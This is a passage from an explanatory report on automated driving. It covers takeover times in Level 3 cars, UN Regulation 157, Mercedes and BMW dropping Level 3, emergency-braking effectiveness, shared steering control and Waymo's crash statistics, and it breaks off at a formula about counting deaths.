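*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examined non-emergency takeovers without time pressure. The 26 participants travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h) on a simulated motorway while either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), requests to take over came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, and drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Those who had been reading took longer, and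 their times varied more.

The university describes these as the times drivers "needed", which is too strong because nobody had a deadline. The person who took 25.7 seconds might have managed in five with a stopped lorry ahead. The spread is still a problem for a designer who must choose one length of warning for everybody. Stanton argued that designers should accommodate the full range of times, because a warning based on the average would give slower drivers too little time. Eriksson warned against using a figure such as seven seconds, taken from emergency experiments, for routine handovers. Hurried drivers may swerve or brake harshly, which is acceptable to avoid a crash but creates unnecessary danger in a routine handover.

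Steering takes longer still to settle. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, had drivers use an automated system on a gently curving simulated motorway. The system switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for at least 10 seconds. Drivers made few steering corrections for about 10 seconds after control returned to them. They then made a burst of corrections, and their steering became stable only after 35 to 40 seconds. They did better when the system switched off on schedule. When it switched off because they had been looking away, their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds.

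Drivers may be safe sooner than 40 seconds after a takeover. Merat and colleagues measured how steadily people steered and where they looked, and a car can move about a little within its lane without endangering anyone. None of the drives was manual throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the unsteadiness came from the automation. The sample is also small. Merat and colleagues report results for 37 drivers, although 46 completed the study and 12 had missing data, which would leave 34. However, the drivers were experienced and already knew the simulator, and there was no obstacle in the road at the scheduled takeovers, so drivers would probably take at least as long to settle after a harder takeover.

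The distances below show why speed matters. The first Level 3 rules and cars were limited to 60 km/h, Mercedes later raised its limit to 95 km/h in Germany, and the international rules now allow 130 km/h.

| Time after the request | At 60 km/h | At 95 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds (average takeover) | 45 m | 71 m | 97 m |
| 10 seconds | 167 m | 264 m | 361 m |
| 25.7 seconds (slowest unhurried takeover) | 428 m | 678 m | 928 m |
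| 40 seconds (steering settled) | 667 m | 1,056 m | 1,444 m |

The last row is only approximate because Merat and colleagues timed drivers from the moment the automation switched off. A driver who gets a warning first has some time to prepare.

### What lengthens a takeover

Holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time in the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds. One reason is that drivers need more time to move their arms from the device to the wheel than to perceive the request and think about it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that drivers not use hand-held devices if a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display as a safer alternative.

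They also built a statistical model of all 520 averages. It starts from an urgent takeover at Level 3 or above, with an audible request, a driver looking at a fixed screen and no other traffic to consider. The predicted time is 2.15 seconds. A hand-held device raises it by about 26%, to 2.71 seconds, and traffic that the driver has to take into account raises it by about 20%, to 2.58 seconds. The model adds effects on a logarithmic scale, so in seconds they multiply:

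2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25 seconds

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 40 metres in the extra 1.1 seconds. The delay is an average, so many drivers holding a phone in traffic would take longer.

People took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when the request included sound or vibration than when it was only visual, although this comparison rests on five or fewer studies. A person who is reading can easily miss a message on the dashboard.

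Sleepiness is more worrying and less well studied. Having their eyes closed beforehand slowed drivers' takeovers by 1.19 seconds, but this again comes from five or fewer studies, and lying back with closed eyes in a laboratory isn't the same as being asleep. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness in their model because many papers did not record it. They point out that crashes may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that an average takeover time is a poor guide to those. A Level 3 driver is not supposed to sleep, but a tired one is more likely to after an hour with no driving to do.

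Age had no consistent effect, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Practice did have a consistent effect, with drivers taking over about one second faster the second time. This is encouraging for training, though Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use applies here too.

### What the experiments leave out

Only five of the 129 studies in the review by Zhang and colleagues used a real car. Participants in a simulator know they can't be hurt, which may make them slower to respond than they would be on a road. Other features of the experiments probably make them faster. Participants know they are being tested, so they can guess that a request is coming, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition. The average also excludes people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues say their review can't establish how much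 time is safe.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) nevertheless cites an average takeover time of about 2.72 seconds and describes it as generally considered the minimum time for regaining control safely. An average can't be a safe minimum, because many drivers need longer than that.

A car can give early warning of a limit only if it detects that limit early. In the paper's own tests of three situations that caused lane departures, one real car issued its warning an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. Both fall far short of the several seconds that SAE International expects of a Level 3 system.

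Sometimes the car gives no warning. Merat and Louw describe a simulator experiment in which the automation failed silently, as it might if the lane markings disappeared. Drivers who had been doing a search task on a screen near the gear lever took longer to take over than drivers who had only been watching the road. They also left their lane more often and looked around more erratically. This may have been partly because they were checking the dashboard to see whether the automation was still on.

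*Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined how drivers decide what to do when the car suggests an action that might be wrong. The researchers first asked 315 people how much they would gain or lose from various choices of route, overtaking manoeuvres and attempts to avoid a collision. They then ran two simulator studies, each with 54 people, and scored each choice by the value people had placed on its outcomes, weighted by how often the car's suggestions were right. With more than 3.5 seconds to decide, drivers came close to the best possible score. With less time, they made simple, cautious choices, such as avoiding a collision whatever the car suggested.

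Such caution may be sensible when a real collision is coming, but a needless swerve on a motorway can cause one. The 3.5 seconds also shouldn't be taken as the time a whole takeover takes, because these drivers were judging a suggestion the car had already made, which is easier than looking up from a book and working out what is wrong.

Many newer experiments still time only the first physical response. *Highly automated driving* (2025) gave drivers eight seconds and counted pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button as a response. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026) used a five-second warning and measured how quickly people pressed a "takeover" button. These are reasonable ways to study reaction time, but a person can press a button while still thinking about her messages. A systematic review from 2026, *Towards Safe and Comfortable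 Vehicle Control Transitions*, treats takeover time as the minimum a time budget has to cover. A car that gives drivers only that long leaves them no margin for a mistake.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 is the international standard for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads. It came into force in January 2021 and, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), originally covered systems operating at up to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), amendments that came into force in January 2023 raised the maximum to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency says in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* that the system performs the driving task "instead of the driver".

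The person has 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request, according to *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a British government report. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the system to manage all situations while it is driving, including failures. If the driver does not respond, the system must be able to stop the car.

Ten seconds is nearly four times the average takeover time in the experiments, and it matches earlier advice. Zhang and colleagues discuss one review that concluded 10 seconds was adequate and another that concluded less than seven was insufficient for a fully distracted driver. But 10 seconds is much shorter than the slowest unhurried takeover and only about a quarter of the time steering took to settle. The evidence suggests 10 seconds is enough for most alert people to get back to the controls and make sense of a fairly simple scene. It doesn't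 support relying on everyone to do so, which is why the automatic stop is so important.

If the car brakes steadily at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, it needs another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop from 130 km/h. It has already covered 361 metres while waiting for the person to respond, so the total is 524 metres. The car must therefore either detect its limit more than half a kilometre ahead or cope with whatever it meets over that distance. At 60 km/h the total is only about 200 metres.

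Many dangers appear much closer than that, and the regulation requires a Level 3 car to handle them itself rather than rely on a person who may be reading. If another car cuts in too closely, the system has to restore a safe following distance and may brake hard if an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary, according to Lexploria's copy of the original text. Takeover requests are for limits that the car can detect in time.

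The original text also requires the car to switch off its own displays when it asks the person to take over. This favours watching a film on the built-in screen over watching one on a phone, because the car can't stop a film on a phone.

### How Level 3 shades into Level 4

A Level 3 car that stops safely when nobody responds already does part of the job that defines Level 4. The more reliably it can do this, the less its safety depends on the person. For requests that go unanswered, the relationship is:

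dangerous failures per km = requests per km × share the person does not answer × share of stops that go wrong

Suppose, using invented figures, that a car issues one request every 100 km, its driver fails to answer 2% of them, and one in ten of the automatic stops that follow goes wrong. There would be one dangerous failure every 50,000 km. If only one stop in 1,000 went wrong, the car would hardly need its driver for safety, because even a driver who slept through every request would face one dangerous failure every 100,000 km, half the earlier rate.

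The formula leaves out the driver who responds too soon. An automatic stop protects her if she does nothing, but not once she has taken the wheel and switched the system off. As automatic stops improve, these premature takeovers will make up a larger share of the remaining danger. A designer could have the car keep control until the driver shows she is ready, for instance by looking at the road for a few seconds. But the car would then sometimes block a driver who had seen a hazard it had missed.

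The car could also stop automatically instead of asking the driver to take over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites two groups of researchers who recommended this for situations in which they found that drivers could hardly ever stabilise the car after taking over. The car would then behave like a Level 4 system in those situations, but the problem of where to stop would remain.

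Regulators are also starting to treat the two levels less separately. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to stop applying Regulation 157 to lane keeping systems already approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving systems.

This makes Level 3 commercially awkward. A manufacturer offering it at motorway speed has to build a car that can watch the road, handle emergencies and stop by itself. That is much of what a Level 4 motorway system requires, but the customer still can't go to sleep. At low speed the engineering is easier, but the customer gets less for her money.

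### Why Mercedes and BMW dropped it

In December 2021 Mercedes became the first carmaker to meet the international requirements for a Level 3 system, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Mercedes began selling the system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022. It worked at up to 60 km/h in dense traffic, and Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h. The American version followed in 2023 and worked only in clear daylight on certain highways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). BMW's Level 3 system, in the 7 Series, was called Personal Pilot.

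In 2026, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class and EQS, and BMW withdrew Personal Pilot. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* says both companies are giving up Level 3 "for now".

Mercedes gave weak demand and high production costs as its reasons, and both are plausible. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that American customers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year to use it. For someone who spent 100 hours a year in suitable traffic jams, the subscription alone would have come to $25 for each hour of looking away. Mercedes had also lost its supplier of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It ended its contract with Luminar in 2025 because Luminar had not met the terms, and Luminar later declared bankruptcy.

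The narrow operating conditions help to explain the weak demand. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that Jörg Burzer, Mercedes's chief technology officer, said the company had been "too early" and had learned that it must work on what customers want. Mercedes is now promoting its Level 2 city system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, which drivers can use for far more of their journeys. That is a commercial reason to favor Level 2, but it doesn't change the evidence that people supervise such systems badly.

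Regulation may have contributed, since eyes-off driving was legal only in some places. But it can't fully explain the low speed in Germany, because Drive Pilot never went above 95 km/h, even after the UN limit rose to 130 km/h in January 2023. Liability is another plausible reason, since a company that tells drivers they may look away takes on more of the responsibility for a crash, though Mercedes did not give this reason in any of these accounts.

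It did not blame the handover either. None of the accounts mentions a crash or a failed takeover. The withdrawal isn't evidence of whether drivers took over safely, since few people used the system, and mostly in slow traffic. The handover may still have mattered indirectly. A low speed limit keeps the distances in the table short, but it also rules out most motorway driving, where customers would most value being able to look away. If Mercedes chose the limit partly to keep those distances short, the difficulty of the handover helped make the product unattractive without causing an accident. That is only an inference, and the cost and range of the sensors could also explain the limit. BMW's reasons may differ from Mercedes's.

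Reports differ on what Mercedes will do next. According to Motor1, it intends to skip Level 3 and concentrate on Level 4, which Burzer expects in its production cars only after 2030. Auto.cz agrees about Level 4 but reports that Mercedes is still developing a new Level 3 system, MB.Drive Pilot, for speeds of up to 130 km/h and a wider range of weather. Georges Massing, who leads the development of its assistance systems, said in June 2026 that the company was not giving up on Level 3. In October, Burzer said the new version could come in the next few years. The Auto.cz account is more convincing because it draws on several statements made over the year. Jacobs reports that a Mercedes spokesman had also told The Verge earlier in 2026 that a more useful system would arrive within two or three years.

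A system that worked at 130 km/h would address the complaint that Drive Pilot was useful only in traffic jams. At that speed, the car would travel 361 metres in the 10 seconds after a takeover request, compared with 167 metres at Drive Pilot's original speed limit.

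## Keeping the person driving, with the machine as backup

The main alternative to full automation is to keep the person driving and use the car as backup. The machine then does the tedious job of watching for rare events, and it does so without tiring, since a radar measures the gap ahead as often after five hours as after five minutes.

Engineers can build such a car in two main ways. In one, the car intervenes only when a crash is close. In the other, the car and the person steer together all the time, and through the wheel the person feels what the car is doing and the car senses what the person is doing. Millions of cars already have the first design, so researchers can look for its effects in crash records.

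### Braking at the last moment

Automatic emergency braking works roughly like this:

1. Sensors measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing.
2. If a collision looks likely, the car warns the driver.
3. If she brakes too gently, the car adds braking force.
4. If she doesn't brake at all, the car brakes by itself.
5. Once the danger has passed, she carries on driving.

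In one American test, a car travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) approaches another moving at 20 mph (32 km/h), so the gap closes at about 11.2 metres per second. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, the rear car can match the other's speed before the gap shrinks by more than about 8 metres. The system can therefore wait until about 0.7 seconds before impact, which leaves the driver plenty of time to act first. If it starts braking only when the gap is 4 metres, the cars collide at a relative speed of 28 km/h, rather than the 40 km/h they would reach without braking, and with about half the energy.

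### How many crashes it prevents

The best recent estimates come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers share data with NHTSA. The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs PARTS and analyses the data. The partnership's 2025 paper, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, matched 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers, not including Tesla, with police reports of crashes in 16 states from 2016 to 2023.

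The crash reports don't show how far each car had driven, so PARTS compared how often cars hit another car from behind with how often they were hit from behind themselves. Automatic braking can prevent the first kind of crash but should make little difference to a car's chance of being hit from behind, so the number of those crashes gives a rough measure of how much time the cars spend in traffic. Cars with automatic braking hit another car from behind 115,248 times and were hit from behind 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.316. For cars without it, the figures were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.756.

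1 − (0.316 ÷ 0.756) ≈ 58%

That raw figure is probably too high, partly because cars with automatic braking tend to be newer, and newer cars crash less anyway. After adjusting for model year, the driver's age, the weather and other factors, PARTS estimated that automatic braking reduces front-to-rear crashes by 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a follow-up using the same vehicles, looked at how badly people were hurt. It also covered braking for pedestrians and three features that help drivers stay in their lane.

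| Feature | Type of crash | Reduction in all crashes | Reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle in front | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 7.9% |
| Lane departure warning alone | Leaving the road | Not significant | Not significant |
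| Warning plus brief steering corrections | Leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| Warning, brief corrections and continuous lane centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% |

Braking for the vehicle ahead is also improving. Its estimated effect rose from 44% in the oldest cars to 53% in the newest. In the earlier study, it rose from 46% to 52%.

The narrow confidence interval around 49% makes the estimate look more certain than it is, since the interval allows only for chance. So few cars built from 2020 onwards lacked automatic braking that PARTS had to assume earlier trends had continued. Being hit from behind may also be an imperfect measure of exposure, as PARTS acknowledges. If automatic brakes stop cars so abruptly that other drivers run into them more often, the method would count those extra crashes as evidence that the brakes work. The estimate could also be too low, because PARTS knew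 which features each car had when it left the factory but not whether the driver had switched them off.

Even so, an effect of about half is too large for these problems to explain away easily. It already takes into account any crashes caused by drivers paying less attention because they have automatic brakes, so the brakes prevent far more of these crashes than any such inattention causes. Unlike a Level 2 system, emergency braking gives the driver little reason to stop watching, because she still has to steer.

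The results for lane features are much weaker, but they bear directly on the choice between the two remedies. Cars that could steer continuously did no better overall than cars that made only brief corrections. This doesn't support the idea that a car becomes safer by doing more of the steering while a person supervises, but it can't rule out a benefit, because the two estimates are imprecise and nobody knows how many drivers had the features on.

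Automatic braking works less well in the dark, on wet roads, on curves and at junctions. It also prevents fewer crashes when the vehicle ahead is a motorcycle, bus or lorry, although the numbers for these are small. PARTS had too few pedestrian crashes to tell whether darkness mattered. David Harkey of IIHS said in 2024 that his institute's research had shown existing pedestrian systems performing poorly in the dark, according to Carrier Management. He welcomed an NHTSA rule that would require all new passenger vehicles, by September 2029, to have automatic braking that detects pedestrians by day and night. Harris, Cheatum and Brown explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026) that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration have since left carmakers unsure when the rule will take effect, or in what form.

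### Steering together through the wheel

Emergency braking acts for only a second or two, whereas in haptic shared control ("haptic" means relating to touch) the car helps steer all the time. Software works out a path, and a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards it. The driver holds the wheel and feels a light pull. If she agrees, she lets her hands follow. If she wants to give a cyclist more room when passing, she pushes against the pull, and the car goes where the combined forces take it. She can feel from the pull what the car is about to do, and she never has to take back control because she keeps it throughout.

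The alternative is traded control, in which the car and the person take turns steering. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared the two in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Meaningful human control requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a person who understands their role. The researchers tested whether drivers felt they had this control and whether their behaviour would reveal it.

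The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push back. They drove along about 1.4 km of country road nine times, once without assistance and four times with each kind of assistance. The car kept to 50 km/h, and they had no pedals. They had to overtake slower vehicles in the opposite lane while avoiding oncoming traffic. At some point in every assisted drive, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected him. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes and that they had to intervene.

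Under traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied a torque of more than 0.2 newton-metres to the wheel, about what a 100-gram weight would exert hanging from the side of the rim. It began to take over again once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second. Under shared control, the driver and the automation could both apply torque to the wheel at the same time.

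Under shared control, drivers reacted faster to the failures, intervened more often, used less peak force and kept a larger safety margin before a collision with the motorcyclist. The difference in reaction time was large, at 1.33 standard deviations, but George and colleagues detected the driver's response differently in the two conditions, which may explain some of it. The safety margin is a fairer comparison because they calculated it the same way in both, and it differed by only 0.35 standard deviations. The conditions did not differ significantly in how smoothly the car moved or how much the driver and the automation steered against each other.

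After each drive, participants rated statements from 1 to 10. In exploratory comparisons, they rated shared control higher on having enough control, understanding the car, working with it, safety and trust. They felt about equally responsible in both conditions. George and colleagues find this troubling because people may accept responsibility even when the system's limits leave them less able to prevent a crash.

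The researchers mostly failed to link drivers' feelings to their behaviour. Of the 15 relationships they predicted, they confirmed only one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her, although the car was only following a path recorded in advance. Contrary to another prediction, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. A carmaker therefore can't show that drivers are in control just by asking them.

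The sample was small and mostly from a university, and George and colleagues present their findings as preliminary. Both systems were deliberately simple, and the traded version gave no audible warnings. The study gives reason to think that keeping a driver involved in steering helps her catch the car's mistakes, which fits the IIHS survey of owners whose cars let them steer alongside the system. But the study doesn't show how people would behave after months of gentle and usually correct pulls on the wheel. A driver could learn to let her hands follow without thinking, and she would then be only supervising again.

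### When the car should overrule its driver

A backup will sometimes fail when the driver most needs it if she can always cancel it, but it may cause a crash that she could see coming if she never can. In *Designing a Guardian Angel*, Maurer, Erbach and colleagues asked 24 people what they thought of a car that can override its driver. The participants came from the car-parts supplier Bosch and a nearby university, and each experienced two interventions in a simulator.

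In the first, a police car sped across a junction just as the participant pulled out. The participant's car braked and steered slightly left, avoiding a collision. In the second, nobody was in danger. Participants missed a sign because the researchers had asked them to take a photograph and write a message on their phones. The car braked hard and made the turn for them. Half the participants heard only beeps, while the other half heard a spoken explanation.

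After the first intervention, 23 of the 24 participants said they would want such a system in their own car. Opinions of the second were mixed, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that drivers should be able to switch that kind of help off. But in a later questionnaire about trusting a car in critical situations more generally, only eight preferred to hand over control. Ten were undecided and six wanted to drive without automation. People may accept a particular rescue more readily than the general idea of a car taking control. The participants had also seen only correct interventions, and fourteen said they would stop using such technology if it behaved erratically.

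The videos may be more useful to designers than the participants' opinions. Most participants kept pressing the accelerator while the car was intervening to avoid a collision with the police car. If any pressure on that pedal had cancelled the intervention, the car would have crashed. In the missed-turn scenario, by contrast, people actively resisted the car by steering against it or using the pedals. Some who heard the spoken explanation took their foot off the accelerator but then hesitated, and one asked, "may I now drive again?" The car therefore also has to make clear when its intervention is over.

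Whether the car should win a disagreement depends on how likely it is to be right and on what each mistake would cost. If p is the probability that the car is right when it disagrees with the driver, overruling her is worthwhile on average when:

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × harm caused by a needless intervention

Suppose a crash would do 10 units of harm and a needless second of braking 1 unit. The car should then brake if the chance that braking is needed is more than about 9%. A needless swerve into the next lane might do 10 units of harm, so the car should force a swerve only if the chance that it is needed is more than 50%. This is a good reason to give a machine more authority over the brakes than over the steering.

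People can easily overestimate p because drivers rarely need rescuing. Suppose a system catches 99% of real emergencies and raises one false alarm per 100,000 km. If its driver also gets into one real emergency per 100,000 km, about half of the system's interventions will be wrong. That error rate might be acceptable if the system only brakes briefly, but not if it takes the wheel from someone steering around a child.

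A sensible rule would therefore treat passive and deliberate resistance differently. A foot that simply stays on the accelerator shouldn't cancel emergency braking, because the driver probably hasn't noticed the danger. A sudden turn of the wheel or a firm new press of the pedal is better evidence that she has seen something, and the car should usually give way, though this will sometimes be a mistake. The driver in the Katy crash overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and a person who has mistaken one pedal for the other will also press hard. With shared steering, designers can avoid some of this difficulty by limiting the motor's force so that the driver can always overpower it, but she can then also overpower a correct warning.

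### What a backup cannot do

A backup prevents only the errors that it detects in time. By the PARTS estimates, about half of front-to-rear crashes would still happen, along with more than 90% of pedestrian crashes and about 95% of crashes in which a car leaves the road. Some of these gaps will narrow as sensors improve, but others may persist because the machine and the person have trouble in the same conditions. For example, a driver is more likely to miss a pedestrian at night, when the backup may also be less able to detect one.

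A fully automated car also has to recognise a danger before it can avoid it, and if it misses a pedestrian, there is no driver to notice him. When a person drives with the machine as backup, both have to fail before the pedestrian is hit. Full automation is safer only if the car alone makes fewer dangerous mistakes than the person and the backup together, so comparing it with unaided drivers sets the standard too low.

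Even with better sensors, the woman on the motorway could not read or sleep during her 150 km drive, and someone who is blind, too frail or too young to drive could not make the trip alone.

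## What full automation removes and what people still do

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, tried a car that a person had to supervise, then chose to build one that needed no driver. Waymo's driverless taxis now crash much less often than human drivers on similar city streets. They still rely on people working remotely for some decisions. The company decides where the taxis go, which avoids a problem that privately owned cars would face.

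### Why Google gave up on the supervised car

According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), full automation was not the original plan. In the autumn of 2012, Google thought its software was good enough for employees outside the team to try. The volunteers drove a Lexus to the freeway, merged, settled into a single lane and then switched on the self-driving feature, much as owners of Level 2 cars do now.

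Google concluded that the car should do all the driving because people take too long to switch from passenger to driver, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Google self driving car october 2015 report* (2015). An informal trial with a company's own employees is weak evidence, but later studies of Level 2 drivers and the takeover experiments support the same conclusion. This evidence counts only against cars that require a person to resume driving at short notice, and not against automatic emergency braking, since a driver who has it never stops driving.

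In *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes*, Urmson (2015), who directed Google's self-driving car project, wrote that he wanted a vehicle that could "shoulder the entire burden of driving", which would save time lost in traffic and help people who cannot drive. He also wrote that human error causes 94% of accidents. Removing drivers would not prevent all of those, since software also makes mistakes, including some that people would not make. Google's prototype had no pedals or steering wheel, according to Fortune (2015), and the company hoped to commercialise the technology by 2020.

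Waymo now has a better argument, because it compares driverless cars with giving drivers a better backup. Automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes, so it prevents roughly one crash in eight. Waymo says its own cars reduce injury crashes by about 80% across all types of crash, including those at junctions and those involving pedestrians.

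The comparison is a little unfair to the backup because it sets all crashes against injury crashes and leaves out other assistance features. Emergency braking also works in millions of cars on almost any road, whereas Waymo's figure comes from one company's fleet in parts of five urban areas. Even so, if the 80% figure holds up, a gap this large is the strongest published reason to remove the driver altogether.

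Banks, Shaw and Large, in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, agree that automation can deliver its full benefits only if the driver has no part in the driving. Yet they conclude that designers of partly automated cars must keep the driver involved at all times. These positions are consistent because both are reasons to avoid cars in the dangerous middle range of reliability.

### What takes the driver's place

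In a supervised car, the driver also serves as a backup. If the steering motor fails, she turns the wheel herself, and if the computer crashes, she brakes. A Level 4 car needs its own backups, such as a second computer, a second power supply and a second way to steer and brake. Banks and colleagues think hardware and software failures will be inevitable, so they expect automated cars to need several layers of backup, extensive testing and probably compulsory maintenance.

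Suppose, with invented figures, that a steering motor fails once in a million hours and the car then steers with a spare for the 30 seconds it needs to stop. The chance that the spare also fails in those 30 seconds is about one in 120 million, so losing both by coincidence would be rare enough for a designer to ignore. But if 1% of failures, such as a water leak or a software bug, disable both motors at once, the car would lose its steering once in 100 million hours, and nearly all of the remaining danger would come from these shared faults. The car also has to keep checking the spare, because a spare that has already failed is no help.

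Backup parts don't help when the software cannot handle a road, so the company limits where and when the car drives. A taxi service can do this by refusing trips. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. None of the cities in Waymo's crash comparison gets much snow.

City streets also make the minimal risk manoeuvre easier. At the same steady braking rate of 4 metres per second squared, a car stops from 40 km/h in about 15 metres, compared with 163 metres from 130 km/h. There is often a kerb nearby, and traffic behind is moving slowly enough to stop or steer around the car.

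### How often Waymo's cars crash

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires of companies operating automated vehicles.

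Waymo's researchers base the human benchmark on police-reported crashes and mileage from the areas where Waymo drives. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. A team including Kusano, Scanlon and Victor published the methods in peer-reviewed journals. The results include every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Difference |
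|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row is based on few serious crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 3 instead of about 58. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end.

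The 82% reduction in the last row depends partly on an adjustment. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raise the figure for human drivers to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

Waymo's advantage also varies with the type of crash. At junctions, its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 predicted by the human benchmark. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because careful driving can keep a car from hitting the vehicle in front but does little to prevent it from being hit from behind.

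Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, checked Waymo's record by a different method. IIHS supported the study and released it before peer review. Companies have to report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They counted 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported in about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a driver between 2021 and 2024.

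That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). This reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82% mainly because Teoh and colleagues included crashes that only damaged property. For crashes with injuries, they found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's. They also found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did.

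The study counts crashes independently, but it uses Waymo's own mileage and the crash reports that companies file. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on guidelines for such comparisons. If Waymo overstated its mileage, both analyses would make its cars look safer than they are. Overstatement seems unlikely to explain a difference this big, since the 68% would disappear only if Waymo had driven less than a third of the distance it claims.

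### What the comparison leaves out

IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the results show the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The most obvious limit is the mix of roads. Waymo has started driving on freeways but has too few miles there for a comparison. A recall in June 2026 over cars entering freeway construction zones covered 3,871 vehicles, according to Centrum.cz. The woman on the motorway also needed help at roadworks, so a good record on city streets may not carry over to her trip.

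The results also cover only Waymo, the one company that publishes mileage detailed enough for this kind of study. Teoh and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to its competitors. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

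Many of Waymo's miles involve no passengers. In the IIHS-supported study, 31 of the 64 cars were empty when they crashed, so nobody aboard could be injured. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car and that the reduction in airbag crashes, which doesn't depend on passengers, is just as large. Empty seats therefore probably explain part of the fall in injuries, but not all of it. Empty trips also add traffic, but a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes rose.

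The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo argues that this is how people actually drive, which is reasonable for judging whether its taxis make a city's roads safer today. Choosing between the two remedies requires a harder comparison, between the taxis and an ordinary driver in a modern car with a good backup.

The nearest evidence is a study of insurance claims over about 25 million miles, which Waymo carried out with Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for damaged property and 92% fewer for injuries than all human-driven cars. Compared only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Newer cars are more likely to have automatic brakes, so the similar results suggest that backing up human drivers with these brakes removes little of the difference on these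 streets. The comparison can only suggest this, because not every newer car had the best systems and owners of newer cars may drive differently from other people.

### Why deaths are harder to count

Deaths are so rare per mile that a dangerous fleet can go a long way without one. Suppose that deaths occur at random at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then:

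e^(−rn)

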